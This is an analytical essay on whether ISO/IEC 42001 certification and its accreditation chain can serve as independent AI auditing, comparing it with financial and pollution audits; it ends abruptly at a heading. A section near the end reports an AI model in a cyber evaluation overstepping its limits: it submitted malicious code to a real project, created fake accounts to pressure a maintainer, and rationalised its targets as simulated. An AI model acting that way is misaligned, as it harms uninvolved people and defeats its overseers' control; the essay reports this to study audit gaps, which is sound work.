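# ISO/IEC 42001 certification and accreditation as a model for AI auditing

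## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and how a certificate is issued

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for organisations that develop, provide or use artificial intelligence (AI). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, covering who is responsible for it, how staff assess risks, what records they keep and what happens when something goes wrong. An organisation that thinks it meets these requirements can pay a certification body, usually a private firm, to audit it and issue a certificate. Accreditation bodies assess whether the certification bodies are competent and impartial.

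The same arrangement has existed for decades in fields such as quality management, so it is an obvious candidate for anyone who wants independent AI audits without building a system from scratch. Its suitability depends first on what the certificate covers.

### The management system

A management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to set and pursue objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 applies this idea to AI, and certification covers the organisation's AI management system (AIMS), not a model or product. The clause headings are the same as in ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), so a company certified to either standard already has much of the structure in place. ISO sells the standard, but the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), is free to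 read.

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the plan-do-check-act cycle. Under clause 4, a small company that trains a model to rank job applications and sells it to employers would determine its role (here, a producer of AI), list the parties with a stake in what it does, and set the boundary of its management system. Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, including risk assessment, and clause 7 covers resources, staff competence and documents. Under clause 8, the company carries out its plans and repeats its risk assessments at set intervals or when something significant changes. Clause 9 covers checking through monitoring, internal audits and a review by top management. Clause 10 requires the company to correct any nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) and look for its cause so that it does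 not recur.

Most of the standard's substance is in clause 6. The company first writes its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then identifies risks, estimates their consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, judges their likelihood where it can, and ranks them. The standard sets no threshold for unacceptable risk. Dhiman (2026) points out in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the definition has to come from context, contract or law. Our company might set a maximum gap between the scores of equally qualified men and women. A rival could choose a wider gap and still conform, as long as it followed a consistent process, documented it and dealt with the law that applied to it.

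The company must also carry out a separate AI system impact assessment to determine how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must document the results and take them into account in the risk assessment. It does not have to publish them, but it can share them with interested parties where it thinks this appropriate.

After ranking its risks, the company chooses controls, which are measures to reduce or contain those risks, and checks its choice against the reference list in Annex A to make sure it has missed nothing necessary. The list has 38 controls under nine headings: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI system life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI systems, and relations with third parties and customers. Each heading is usually counted as one objective, although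 the life-cycle heading contains two. Not every control is compulsory. The company records its selection in a statement of applicability, with a reason for each control it includes or leaves out.

Some of the controls are ordinary. One requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with an AI system, and the guidance in Annex B recommends anonymity, protection from reprisals and a route to management. Another requires a process for recording where data came from, throughout the life of the data and the system.

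The control on verification and validation matters more for AI auditing. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. The organisation must define and document measures for both and specify criteria for using them. Annex B suggests that these might include testing methods, test data that represent the intended domain, acceptable error rates and conditions for release. It also says that the organisation should evaluate the system against its documented criteria and, if the system falls short, reconsider the intended use or manage the deficiency. So our company might assemble past applications from the industries it sells to, set a maximum error rate and hold back any version that exceeds it. This control is the closest ISO/IEC 42001 comes to model evaluation, the direct testing of what an AI model can do and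 how it behaves. The company chooses the tests, sets the pass mark and runs the tests itself, and its statement of applicability need not justify departures from Annex B's guidance.

### The chain above the client

Certification bodies that audit AI management systems follow two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to all bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI, including rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and audit length. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025) notes that accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria when they assess a certification body.

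An accreditation assessment starts with a document review. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a form used by India's accreditation body, NABCB, covers both standards clause by clause. The certifier lists the procedure or document it uses to meet each requirement, and the assessors mark "yes" or "no" and add comments. Assessors also observe the certifier's staff during real audits. During its pilot programme, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) witnessed audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. The accreditation body judges how the certifier audits from its files and a sample of its work, without re-auditing every client.

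UKAS and its best-known American counterpart, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), do much the same job but differ in legal standing. UKAS is a private non-profit company that the British government appointed as the country's sole national accreditation body under regulations of 2009. ANAB belongs to the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit organisation, and competes with other American accreditation bodies. Its ISO/IEC 42001 programme applies ISO/IEC 42006 and ANAB's own Accreditation Rule 59.

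Accreditation bodies evaluate one another in peer teams against a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and those that pass sign an arrangement to recognise each other's work. UKAS sums up the aim as "Accredited once, accepted everywhere". The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the arrangement for certification until it ceased operations on 1 January 2026, and a sister organisation, ILAC, ran the one for laboratories. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) explains that a single non-profit society, registered in New Zealand, replaced both bodies on that day, with one recognition arrangement covering the scopes of the old two. Existing accreditations carried over.

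ISO/IEC 42001 certificates may not yet be recognised at every level. IAF's *Scopes* describes certificates in the same main scope, such as management systems certification, as "equally reliable" because the certifiers conform to the same standard. It describes certificates in the same sub-scope as "equivalent" because the certifiers' clients also conform to the same standard. The IAF's final list has a sub-scope for ISO/IEC 27001 but none for ISO/IEC 42001. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated's *Approved Resolutions Second General Assembly* (2025) records that the new body's members resolved to recognise the schemes on the IAF's list as it stood at the end of 2025, so AI management systems appear to have been covered at first only by the main scope. Regional practice may be ahead, since the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation, APAC (2026), already lists AI management systems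 among its certification scopes.

Accreditation is voluntary for certifiers, so a firm that no accreditation body has assessed can still audit a client against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue a certificate. *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), a press release from the British certification body BSI carried by ITWeb, raised the prospect of a "wild west" in AI audit services. BSI sells accredited certification and had a reason to put it that way, but accredited and unaccredited certificates do differ, and a buyer who sees only the words "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" cannot tell which kind a company holds.

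### From application to renewal

The rules for certification come mostly from ISO/IEC 17021-1, with additions from ISO/IEC 42006, and the NABCB form reproduces both. Our company applies by describing its processes, its legal obligations, the work it outsources and the scope it wants. It must also disclose any consultant who helped build the management system. The certification body decides whether it is competent to take the job, and can decline. The body must also confirm that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system and that the statement of applicability reflects them. Without this check, a client could leave its riskiest work out of the scope.

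In stage 1, the auditors review the design of the management system on paper, including the AI policy, the risk assessment and the planned measures. They assess whether the client is ready for stage 2 and write a report identifying anything likely to count as a nonconformity later. The client may get time to fix these problems before the auditors return.

In stage 2, the auditors use interviews, observation and records to evaluate whether the client has put the system into effect and follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They see only a sample of the evidence, and their report must include a disclaimer saying so. They grade each nonconformity as major or minor. A major nonconformity undermines the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and the certification body must verify that the client has corrected it before granting a certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable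 plan to correct it is enough. If the certification body cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

The auditors recommend whether to grant certification, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids the people who carried out the audit from making the decision. If certification is granted, the certificate identifies the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, and it must state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services.

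The certification decision starts a three-year cycle. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit in each of the first two years, the first within 12 months. These audits are smaller than the initial one. They always cover the client's internal audits and management review, its handling of complaints, its response to earlier nonconformities and any changes to the system, but can leave other areas for later audits. Amazon Web Services, for example, announced an accredited certificate covering four AI services in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit, with no findings, in November 2025.

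In the third year, a recertification audit covers all the requirements again. The certification body must finish it before the certificate expires. If it misses that deadline, it has six months to complete the outstanding work. After that, the client must undergo at least another stage 2 audit.

Between audits, the certification body can visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. It must suspend a certificate when the client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses the scheduled audits. A client can also request suspension. The certificate is invalid during suspension. If the client does not resolve the problem in the time allowed, usually no more than six months, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

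### How long the auditors spend

ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on audit time. ISO does not publish the annex free of charge, and the figures here come from a single secondary source, the American audit and advisory firm Sensiba, which attributes them to the standard. Audit time is measured in auditor days, where one auditor day is one auditor working for one day.

| People in scope | AI producer | AI developer or provider | AI user | Several roles |
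|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 17.5 |

Suppose our company has eight full-time staff and four half-time contractors working on AI. Contractors count in proportion to their hours, so the total is 8 + (4 × 0.5) = 10. A producer with ten people in scope gets 5 auditor days, so two auditors would finish in two and a half days. One more full-time engineer would move the company into the next band, 11 to 15 people, and add an auditor day.

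At the other end, a client with 150 people in scope and several roles gets 17.5 auditor days, less than a week's work for a team of four. Audit time grows much more slowly than headcount: among clients with several roles, one with ten people gets 0.65 of a day per person and one with 175 gets 0.1. The table sets the starting figure by headcount and role, and does not include the number of AI systems or their capabilities. The certification body must also consider the complexity of the client, its technology and the risks of its activities, and it must add time for each nonconformity where it needs to evaluate corrective action.

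### Adoption since 2023

Accredited certification began before ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the rules for it, was complete. Amazon received its certificate in November 2024, eight months before ISO and IEC published the standard in July 2025, so its auditor could not have used the published version. The Singapore Accreditation Council opened its programme using the final draft and planned to switch to the published text when it appeared, according to its *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*.

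UKAS went more slowly. In September 2025 it had seven certification bodies near the end of its pilot and 12 more in a second group. Its first accreditation went to BSI, which announced it that November and already had one from the Dutch accreditation body, RvA. According to the trade outlet EW News, UKAS has since accredited ISOQAR, another member of the first group. BSI added an accreditation from ANAB on 10 March 2026 (BSI, 2026). According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* page, the pilot has concluded, applications are open, and UKAS's ordinary operations team now handles assessments.

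The European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 without modification on 13 March 2026. National standards bodies in 34 countries were given until September 2026 to adopt it, according to the foreword reproduced on iTeh Standards' *Information technology* page. Such adoption does not oblige any company to follow the standard.

It is harder to say how many organisations hold a certificate, because the 2024 edition of ISO's annual survey, the usual source, leaves out ISO/IEC 42001. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reproduces the survey's totals for 16 standards, including 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. Companies and certifiers often announce new ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but these announcements are a poor basis for a count because they can mix accredited certificates with unaccredited ones and seldom record a suspension or withdrawal. CertSearch,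 the IAF's database of accredited certificates, may provide a better basis. The new global body agreed in principle in October 2025 to take it over.

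## The case for accredited certification: independence and competence rules for auditors

An employer that buys our company's ranking model can see how the model treats applicants, but not how the company tested it before selling it or whether anyone acted on complaints. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, call facts that outsiders cannot discover without inside information "Potemkin attributes", and argue that certification is well suited to them. An assessor looks inside the company and reports the result, which gives the company a reason to do the work properly. This argument holds only if the assessors are qualified and independent, gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents, and reassess the company repeatedly.

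Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 certification say that a system with such rules already exists, and that accreditation bodies could add AI to it quickly. ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, a month after the standard came out, and 15 certification bodies had applied by the time ANSI published *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that Canada's national accreditation body has since accredited its first certifier for the standard. UKAS set up a technical advisory committee to define good AI certification and contracted specialists.

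The rules for certifiers are meant to let outsiders rely on the certification. BSI (2025) presents ISO/IEC 42006 as a way for regulators, customers and investors to recognise credible AI governance. The standard's final draft, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds that a scheme for certifying AI products could use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid duplicate tests.

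The UK government accepts part of this case. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, said accreditation could give assurance firms a mark of credibility and, because it rests on international standards, access to foreign markets. But the roadmap judged the market not yet mature enough to benefit fully, and the government chose to start by building a new profession, with a code of ethics and eventually certification or registration of individuals. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, now leads that work, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. The claim that AI auditing needs no new profession therefore goes further than British policy or the position of UKAS, which says its own project contributes to professionalisation. A more modest claim is that certifiers can start now under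 rules that already bind them.

### Independence

ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a certification body, and any entity it controls, from selling management system consultancy to anyone. According to the NABCB form, ISO/IEC 42006 also forbids a certification body from consulting for its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. For example, it cannot act as a client's external data protection officer. It may teach public courses if they contain only generic, publicly available information.

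The certifier may not carry out internal audits for the client either, and ISO/IEC 42006 forbids it to get around this rule by calling them inspections or assessments. During the certification audit, the auditors can point out an opportunity for improvement but cannot recommend a specific solution. If our company's bias tests were inadequate, the auditors could record the nonconformity but could not tell the company which test to use.

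Two-year cooling-off periods also apply to earlier work. They cover certifiers that carried out internal audits of the client's management system, clients that bought consultancy from a body related to the certifier, and individual staff who advised the client. ISO/IEC 17021-1 calls each period a "recognized mitigation" of a threat to impartiality, which is a little weaker than a flat ban.

A certifier cannot outsource ISO/IEC 42001 audits to another organisation. It can hire individual auditors on contract, but they must disclose any past or present relationship with the client. The certifier also cannot suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper if the client hired a particular consultant.

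The liability rule requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent arrangement covering personal injury, property damage and financial loss, in proportion to their clients' annual revenue. A body that certifies large cloud providers therefore needs far more cover than one that certifies firms like ours. According to a note, the cover is for damage arising from breaches of organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001, not for product liability, so the certifier does not guarantee the client's AI system.

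ISO/IEC 42006 also deals with access, which the UK government lists among the main barriers to AI assurance. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it cannot audit adequately without the material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. A determined auditor can therefore insist on access, but the certifier decides what is adequate and has a commercial interest in going ahead.

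### Competence

Before joining an AI audit, an auditor needs a university education or its equivalent, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. The auditor must also complete at least 24 hours of training that covers AI management system audits. In the past five years, they must have done at least ten audit days or three full audits, supervised by someone more experienced. Audits of quality or information security count towards this.

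These thresholds look designed to convert existing auditors, which is probably the only way to get many AI auditors quickly. The UK government reports that assurance firms struggle to find people with the full range of skills. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute found that these firms train AI auditors in house because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. But three working days of training and a year around AI systems will not teach a data protection specialist to judge a developer's test design.

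The standard spreads the required knowledge across the team. Every auditor must know the basic concepts of AI, the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 and the risks of the client's sector. The team as a whole must cover the harder subjects, including bias, data quality, impact assessment, algorithms and machine learning methods. It must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. At our company, one auditor might understand how ranking models learn while the other mainly knows how to run an audit. A technical expert can advise the auditors but cannot act as one.

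Team leaders must also have taken part in every stage of at least three management system audits, and they are supposed to gain this experience under an AI auditor who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had conducted that many in 2025. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore accepts participation in three ISO/IEC 27001 audits in place of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits for up to two years after its year of publication, until the end of 2027.

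A security auditor who meets the other requirements can therefore lead an AI audit today without having taken part in one. The two kinds of audit share a structure, and someone has to lead the first AI audits. Still, a certificate issued in December 2027 would normally run until December 2030, so decisions made under the concession will outlast it by up to three years. Better-qualified leaders may find what the first team missed when they carry out surveillance audits, but these audits do not cover everything.

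### Comparison with financial auditors

Financial auditing is the natural comparison because there, too, a private firm examines a company that pays it, and outsiders rely on the result. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules for auditors of public companies. Under the Act, a private non-profit corporation decides who can perform these audits, investigates auditors and sets fines, according to *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

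| | Audits of US public companies | ISO/IEC 42001 certification |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | States license individual accountants; the audit firm registers with the oversight corporation | Accreditation bodies assess the firm, which approves its own auditors; accreditation is voluntary |
| Inspection | The oversight corporation, which can fine | The accreditation body, which can withdraw accreditation |
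| Rotation | The lead partner changes after five years; the firm can stay | No fixed limit for auditors or firm |
| Other services | The law bars many services for audit clients | The standards bar management system consultancy and internal audits |
| Liability | Investors can sue the auditor in some circumstances | The certifier carries insurance scaled to client revenue; claims depend on contract and national law |
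| Publication | The company publishes the auditor's opinion with its accounts | The client receives the report; the certifier keeps it confidential |

The certification rules on other services are stricter in one respect. A certification body cannot sell management system consultancy to any company, even one it will never certify, while an accounting firm can run a large consulting business as long as it follows the rules for the companies it audits.

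Neither system has strong rules on auditor rotation. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of mandatory rotation, but the act did not include it. The European Union later required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms, generally after ten years, with extensions available. The clauses in the NABCB form contain no such requirement, so a certifier could keep a client for as long as both wanted.

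The bigger differences are in enforcement and disclosure. An American audit firm that loses its registration cannot lawfully audit public companies, whereas a certifier that loses its accreditation can go on issuing unaccredited certificates. A published audit opinion is short, but it lets investors see whether the auditor had reservations. Someone who asks about our company's certificate can normally learn its status, scope, location and standard, but the certifier has no duty to reveal how many nonconformities the auditors found or what they were.

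Individual credentials may narrow the gap in licensing. TRECCERT, a company that certifies professionals, says that ANAB has accredited its personal certificates for ISO/IEC 42001. These resemble a professional qualification, but no one needs them to work as an AI auditor. In ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, Esther Mallowah, the professional accountancy body's head of technology policy, calls ISO/IEC 42006 "a helpful tool" for improving the quality of AI audits but notes that no comprehensive framework for AI assurance exists.

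### Who pays the auditor

All these rules limit what else a certifier can sell, but our company still chooses and pays the certifier that audits it. It can get quotes from several certifiers and later switch to another. It can also ask for background information about each member of the audit team and object to someone, and the certifier must change the team if the objection is valid. The certifier in turn pays its accreditation body. ANAB, for example, lists ISO/IEC 42001 in its fee schedule. Where accreditation bodies compete, as they do in the United States, the certifier has some choice about who checks its work.

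An auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore requires certifiers to analyse threats to their impartiality, including those from their finances, though they carry out this analysis themselves. They must also consult interested parties, such as clients, regulators or consumer groups, and show that commercial pressure does not compromise their decisions.

The best evidence on how much harm such an arrangement can do comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit yearly environmental audits to the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure emissions. Duflo and colleagues point out that ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, relies on the same arrangement.

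The Gujarat system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed specified scientific degrees and fresh certification from the regulator every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, but it barely reviewed the reports because it did not believe them. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

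Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They left 240 under the old system and randomly placed 233 under a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
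- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

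The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. That estimate drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, although they think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly.

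### What accreditation can catch

A defender of accredited certification can fairly reply that Gujarat lacked a functioning check on its auditors, whereas accreditation bodies review certifiers' files and witness some of their audits. A certifier that loses its accreditation can no longer issue accredited certificates to any client, and that loss should outweigh the fee from any one of them. The Gujarat experiment also does not show that AI certifiers falsify their findings.

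But witnessing an audit is different from repeating one. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier and client must agree to the presence of observers beforehand, so the auditors know when an assessor is watching. The assessor can learn whether the auditors are capable of a good audit. The colleges in Gujarat checked work that the auditors had already done, at plants the auditors could not predict.

The ISO system does not use the experiment's remedies of random assignment, payment from a common fund, or paying auditors for accuracy. Its binding table of audit time partly substitutes for the flat fee by making it harder for a certifier to win business by cutting days, but the table does not set the price of a day. The nearest equivalents to repeated readings are witnessed audits and file reviews. Certifiers can visit clients at short notice, but these visits are not an independent check on the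 certifier.

An accreditation body could add surprise re-audits of a random sample of certified clients without changing who pays. The results would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where both teams measured the same chimney against the same limit. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether our company's risk assessment was adequate, since the company writes its own criteria. A second team could still discover that a control listed in the statement of applicability did not exist, or that the first team never opened the test records.

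Re-audits alone would probably not be enough. The experiment tested its changes as a package, so it cannot cleanly separate their effects, although reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues expect repeated readings alone to provide only weak incentives. As long as clients choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business.

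## The case against: the audit does not test how an AI system behaves

An honest, well-qualified team could find that our company meets every requirement and recommend a certificate, even if the ranking model scores women below equally qualified men. This could happen because nobody on the team has to run the model. Better pay rules and better-trained auditors would not change that.

The objection draws on a distinction between three kinds of audit in *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023). A governance audit examines the organisation that builds a model, a model audit examines the model's capabilities and limits after training and before release, and an application audit examines a product built on the model. *Auditing large language models* recommends doing all three and coordinating the results. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is a governance audit, and the worry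 is that people will treat the certificate as evidence about the model or the product.

### What auditors have to look at

The ISO/IEC 17021-1 clauses in the NABCB form require auditors to sample evidence from at least interviews, observation and records. An auditor could therefore also ask our company to run the model on a new batch of applications, but no rule requires it, and five auditor days leave little time for it.

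ISO/IEC 42006 brings the audit closer to testing behaviour than the objection suggests, because auditors must determine whether the client has achieved the objectives it set for its management system. If our company had set a maximum gap between men's and women's scores, the auditors would have to find out whether it had stayed within that limit. But they could rely on the company's own test records, and if the company had set no such objective, they would have no limit to check against.

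The auditors must also judge whether the management system can ensure that the client meets its legal obligations, but according to a note, the audit is not a legal compliance audit. At our company, they would look for a process that keeps track of discrimination law, without deciding whether the model breaks it.

A client can withhold source code, raw data and even records of how well its controls work, if the certifier agrees. This is reasonable for some purposes, since an auditor can confirm that a code review took place without reading the code. But the certificate does not have to mention what the client withheld.

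The certificate does not authorise product labels, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars clients from putting the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or implying that the certifier has approved a product. Our company may therefore advertise that its management system is certified, but not that its ranking model is.

### What the documents can miss

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a management system standard, not a technical specification for individual AI systems. For their own experiment, the researchers rebuilt an emotion-recognition model from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expressions. They assessed it with a different tool, a catalogue by the German research organisation Fraunhofer that asks about the AI system itself.

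The performance records gave an accuracy of about 54% across four emotions, where random guessing would get 25%. Tests then showed that the model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%. It assigned almost equal probability to all four emotions. The entropy of its predictions, which is highest when the probabilities are equal, was 1.38, against a maximum of about 1.386 (ln 4). The accuracy figures could not have revealed this, though part of it may be an artefact of the original training method, which did not push the model towards meaningful probabilities.

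The researchers built a larger model, which passed their assessment with 68% accuracy and 79% confidence. It passed despite being only 46% accurate for people aged 70 and over, partly because that group was not the installation's main audience. So even with testing, the result depends on who sets the pass mark. The experiment was also a self-assessment of one small model, so it does not show how often certified companies' records are misleading.

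### What the scope can leave out

A client proposes the scope of its own certificate. If our company later built a chatbot to interview applicants, it could choose to have only the management system for the ranking model certified. An employer that bought both products might assume the certificate covered both.

The certifier confirms that the scope includes all significant processes and risks. Under ISO/IEC 42006, it must also check that the client's risk assessment extends to the edges of the scope and that the client deals with connections to anything partly outside it, such as shared databases, telecommunications or outsourced work. The audit report must state whether the scope is appropriate, and the scope printed on the certificate must not be misleading or ambiguous.

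These checks should work well against a client that tries to leave out part of a system. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) describes a fictional robot company, Meridian, that excluded its communication network from its management system, although the network carried the commands to stop the robots. An auditor applying ISO/IEC 42006 should catch that. The rules are less clear about a separate system like our chatbot. The company can probably leave the chatbot out as long as the ranking model does not depend on it.

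Scope matters even more for companies that develop the most capable models, because they use those models internally before selling them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI may arise during internal use, often long before release. A certificate that covers only commercial products could leave out this internal use.

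### Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI

Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman, which ANAB accredits, issued it. Anthropic called the certificate "independent validation" of its framework for managing risks, and listed testing "to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's key elements. The auditors may well have confirmed that Anthropic does such testing, but that would not confirm the test results. Neither the announcement nor the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the certificate's scope, though Anthropic offers the certificate itself through its online Trust Center.

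IBM is more specific. Two of its employees, Gauthier and Leist, write in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that its certificate applies to the management system for its Granite language models. Schellman was again the certifier. The process took less than three months, and the auditors found no nonconformities. IBM credits its mature governance, which may be right, since it already had other certifications and a long relationship with Schellman. But a lenient audit would also produce a clean result, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct without the audit report.

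The same article describes stress tests of Granite against real-world threats as going "beyond certification requirements". That phrase, from a certified company, is a fair summary of the objection. The article also quotes IBM's vice president for AI models calling Granite the "first open model family to meet that bar". This wording is in some tension with the rule against implying that a product is certified, although the article explains elsewhere that the certificate covers the management system.

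Secondary sources disagree about whether OpenAI has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but OpenAI's own pages do not list one. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists three audit programmes for its enterprise products: ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 27701 and SOC 2, an American report on security controls. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* adds two standards for cloud security and privacy. OpenAI would have little reason to hide an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while publishing its others, so it probably did not hold one in July 2026.

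### Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

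AISI's researchers then reran the evaluation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Anthropic's certificate, which Schellman had issued about 18 months earlier, gave no warning of this. ISO/IEC 42001 does not prohibit any particular behaviour by a model, so the incident does not prove that Anthropic fails to conform to the standard. Auditors must record each nonconformity against a specific requirement. They would need to find, for example, that Anthropic had ignored its own release criteria or had failed to reassess its risks afterwards. Anthropic published an investigation of the model's conduct, the kind of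 follow-up an auditor would want to see.

The incident also cannot show whether certification makes such conduct more or less likely. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and ten runs included unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Most of the ten involved Mythos 5, and the rest involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several providers. A customer choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI could have learned from the certificate that one had an audited management system, but not which model was more likely to attack a third party's software project.

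### Does the client's own testing answer the objection?

ISO/IEC 42001 already expects companies to test their systems, and a defender of the audit can argue that the auditor's job is to check those tests. At our company, the auditors could pick three recent versions of the ranking model and ask for the test results. They could record a nonconformity if a record was missing or if the company had released a version that exceeded its own error limit. This would catch a careless company, but it would be much less likely to reveal that a carefully run test was a bad one.

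Testing a model can miss risks too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, a risk may depend on whether a company's monitoring covers every place the model runs.

Anthropic found four other incidents that fit this description. They happened during cybersecurity evaluations built by an outside partner. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Tests of Claude's behaviour might not have revealed the misconfiguration. An auditor who asked how Anthropic checks its partners' work might have found it, but could easily have missed it by checking only a small sample.

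Test results can also be hard to interpret. If a model reasons that the people it attacks are simulated, its developer may dismiss the attack as play-acting, but Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such an attack as important evidence of a failure. So a good AI audit probably needs both governance checks and direct tests, and ISO/IEC 42001 certification provides only the first.

### Adding a product certificate

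Product certification schemes could supply the missing tests. They follow ISO/IEC 17065, according to ISO/IEC (2025), and ISO/IEC 17030 also applies if the product is to carry a mark. A product certifier would test our company's ranking model against the scheme's own criteria. It could rely on the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead of re-examining how the company handles complaints or keeps records.

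This answers the objection in principle, but somebody has to write the criteria. A scheme for hiring software would need to settle which groups to compare, on what data, and how large a gap between them is too large. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves those decisions to the company. Europe is developing product standards for high-risk AI, but Autischer and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the set was still incomplete.

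The stated purpose of avoiding "double tests" also creates a risk, because a management system auditor may never have tested the model. If a product certifier accepted the management system certificate in place of its own tests, it could issue a product certificate, which people have more reason to trust, for a model that neither body had tested. ISO/IEC 17065 reduces this risk somewhat by making the product certifier responsible for any earlier results it relies on.

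### CEDAR-42001

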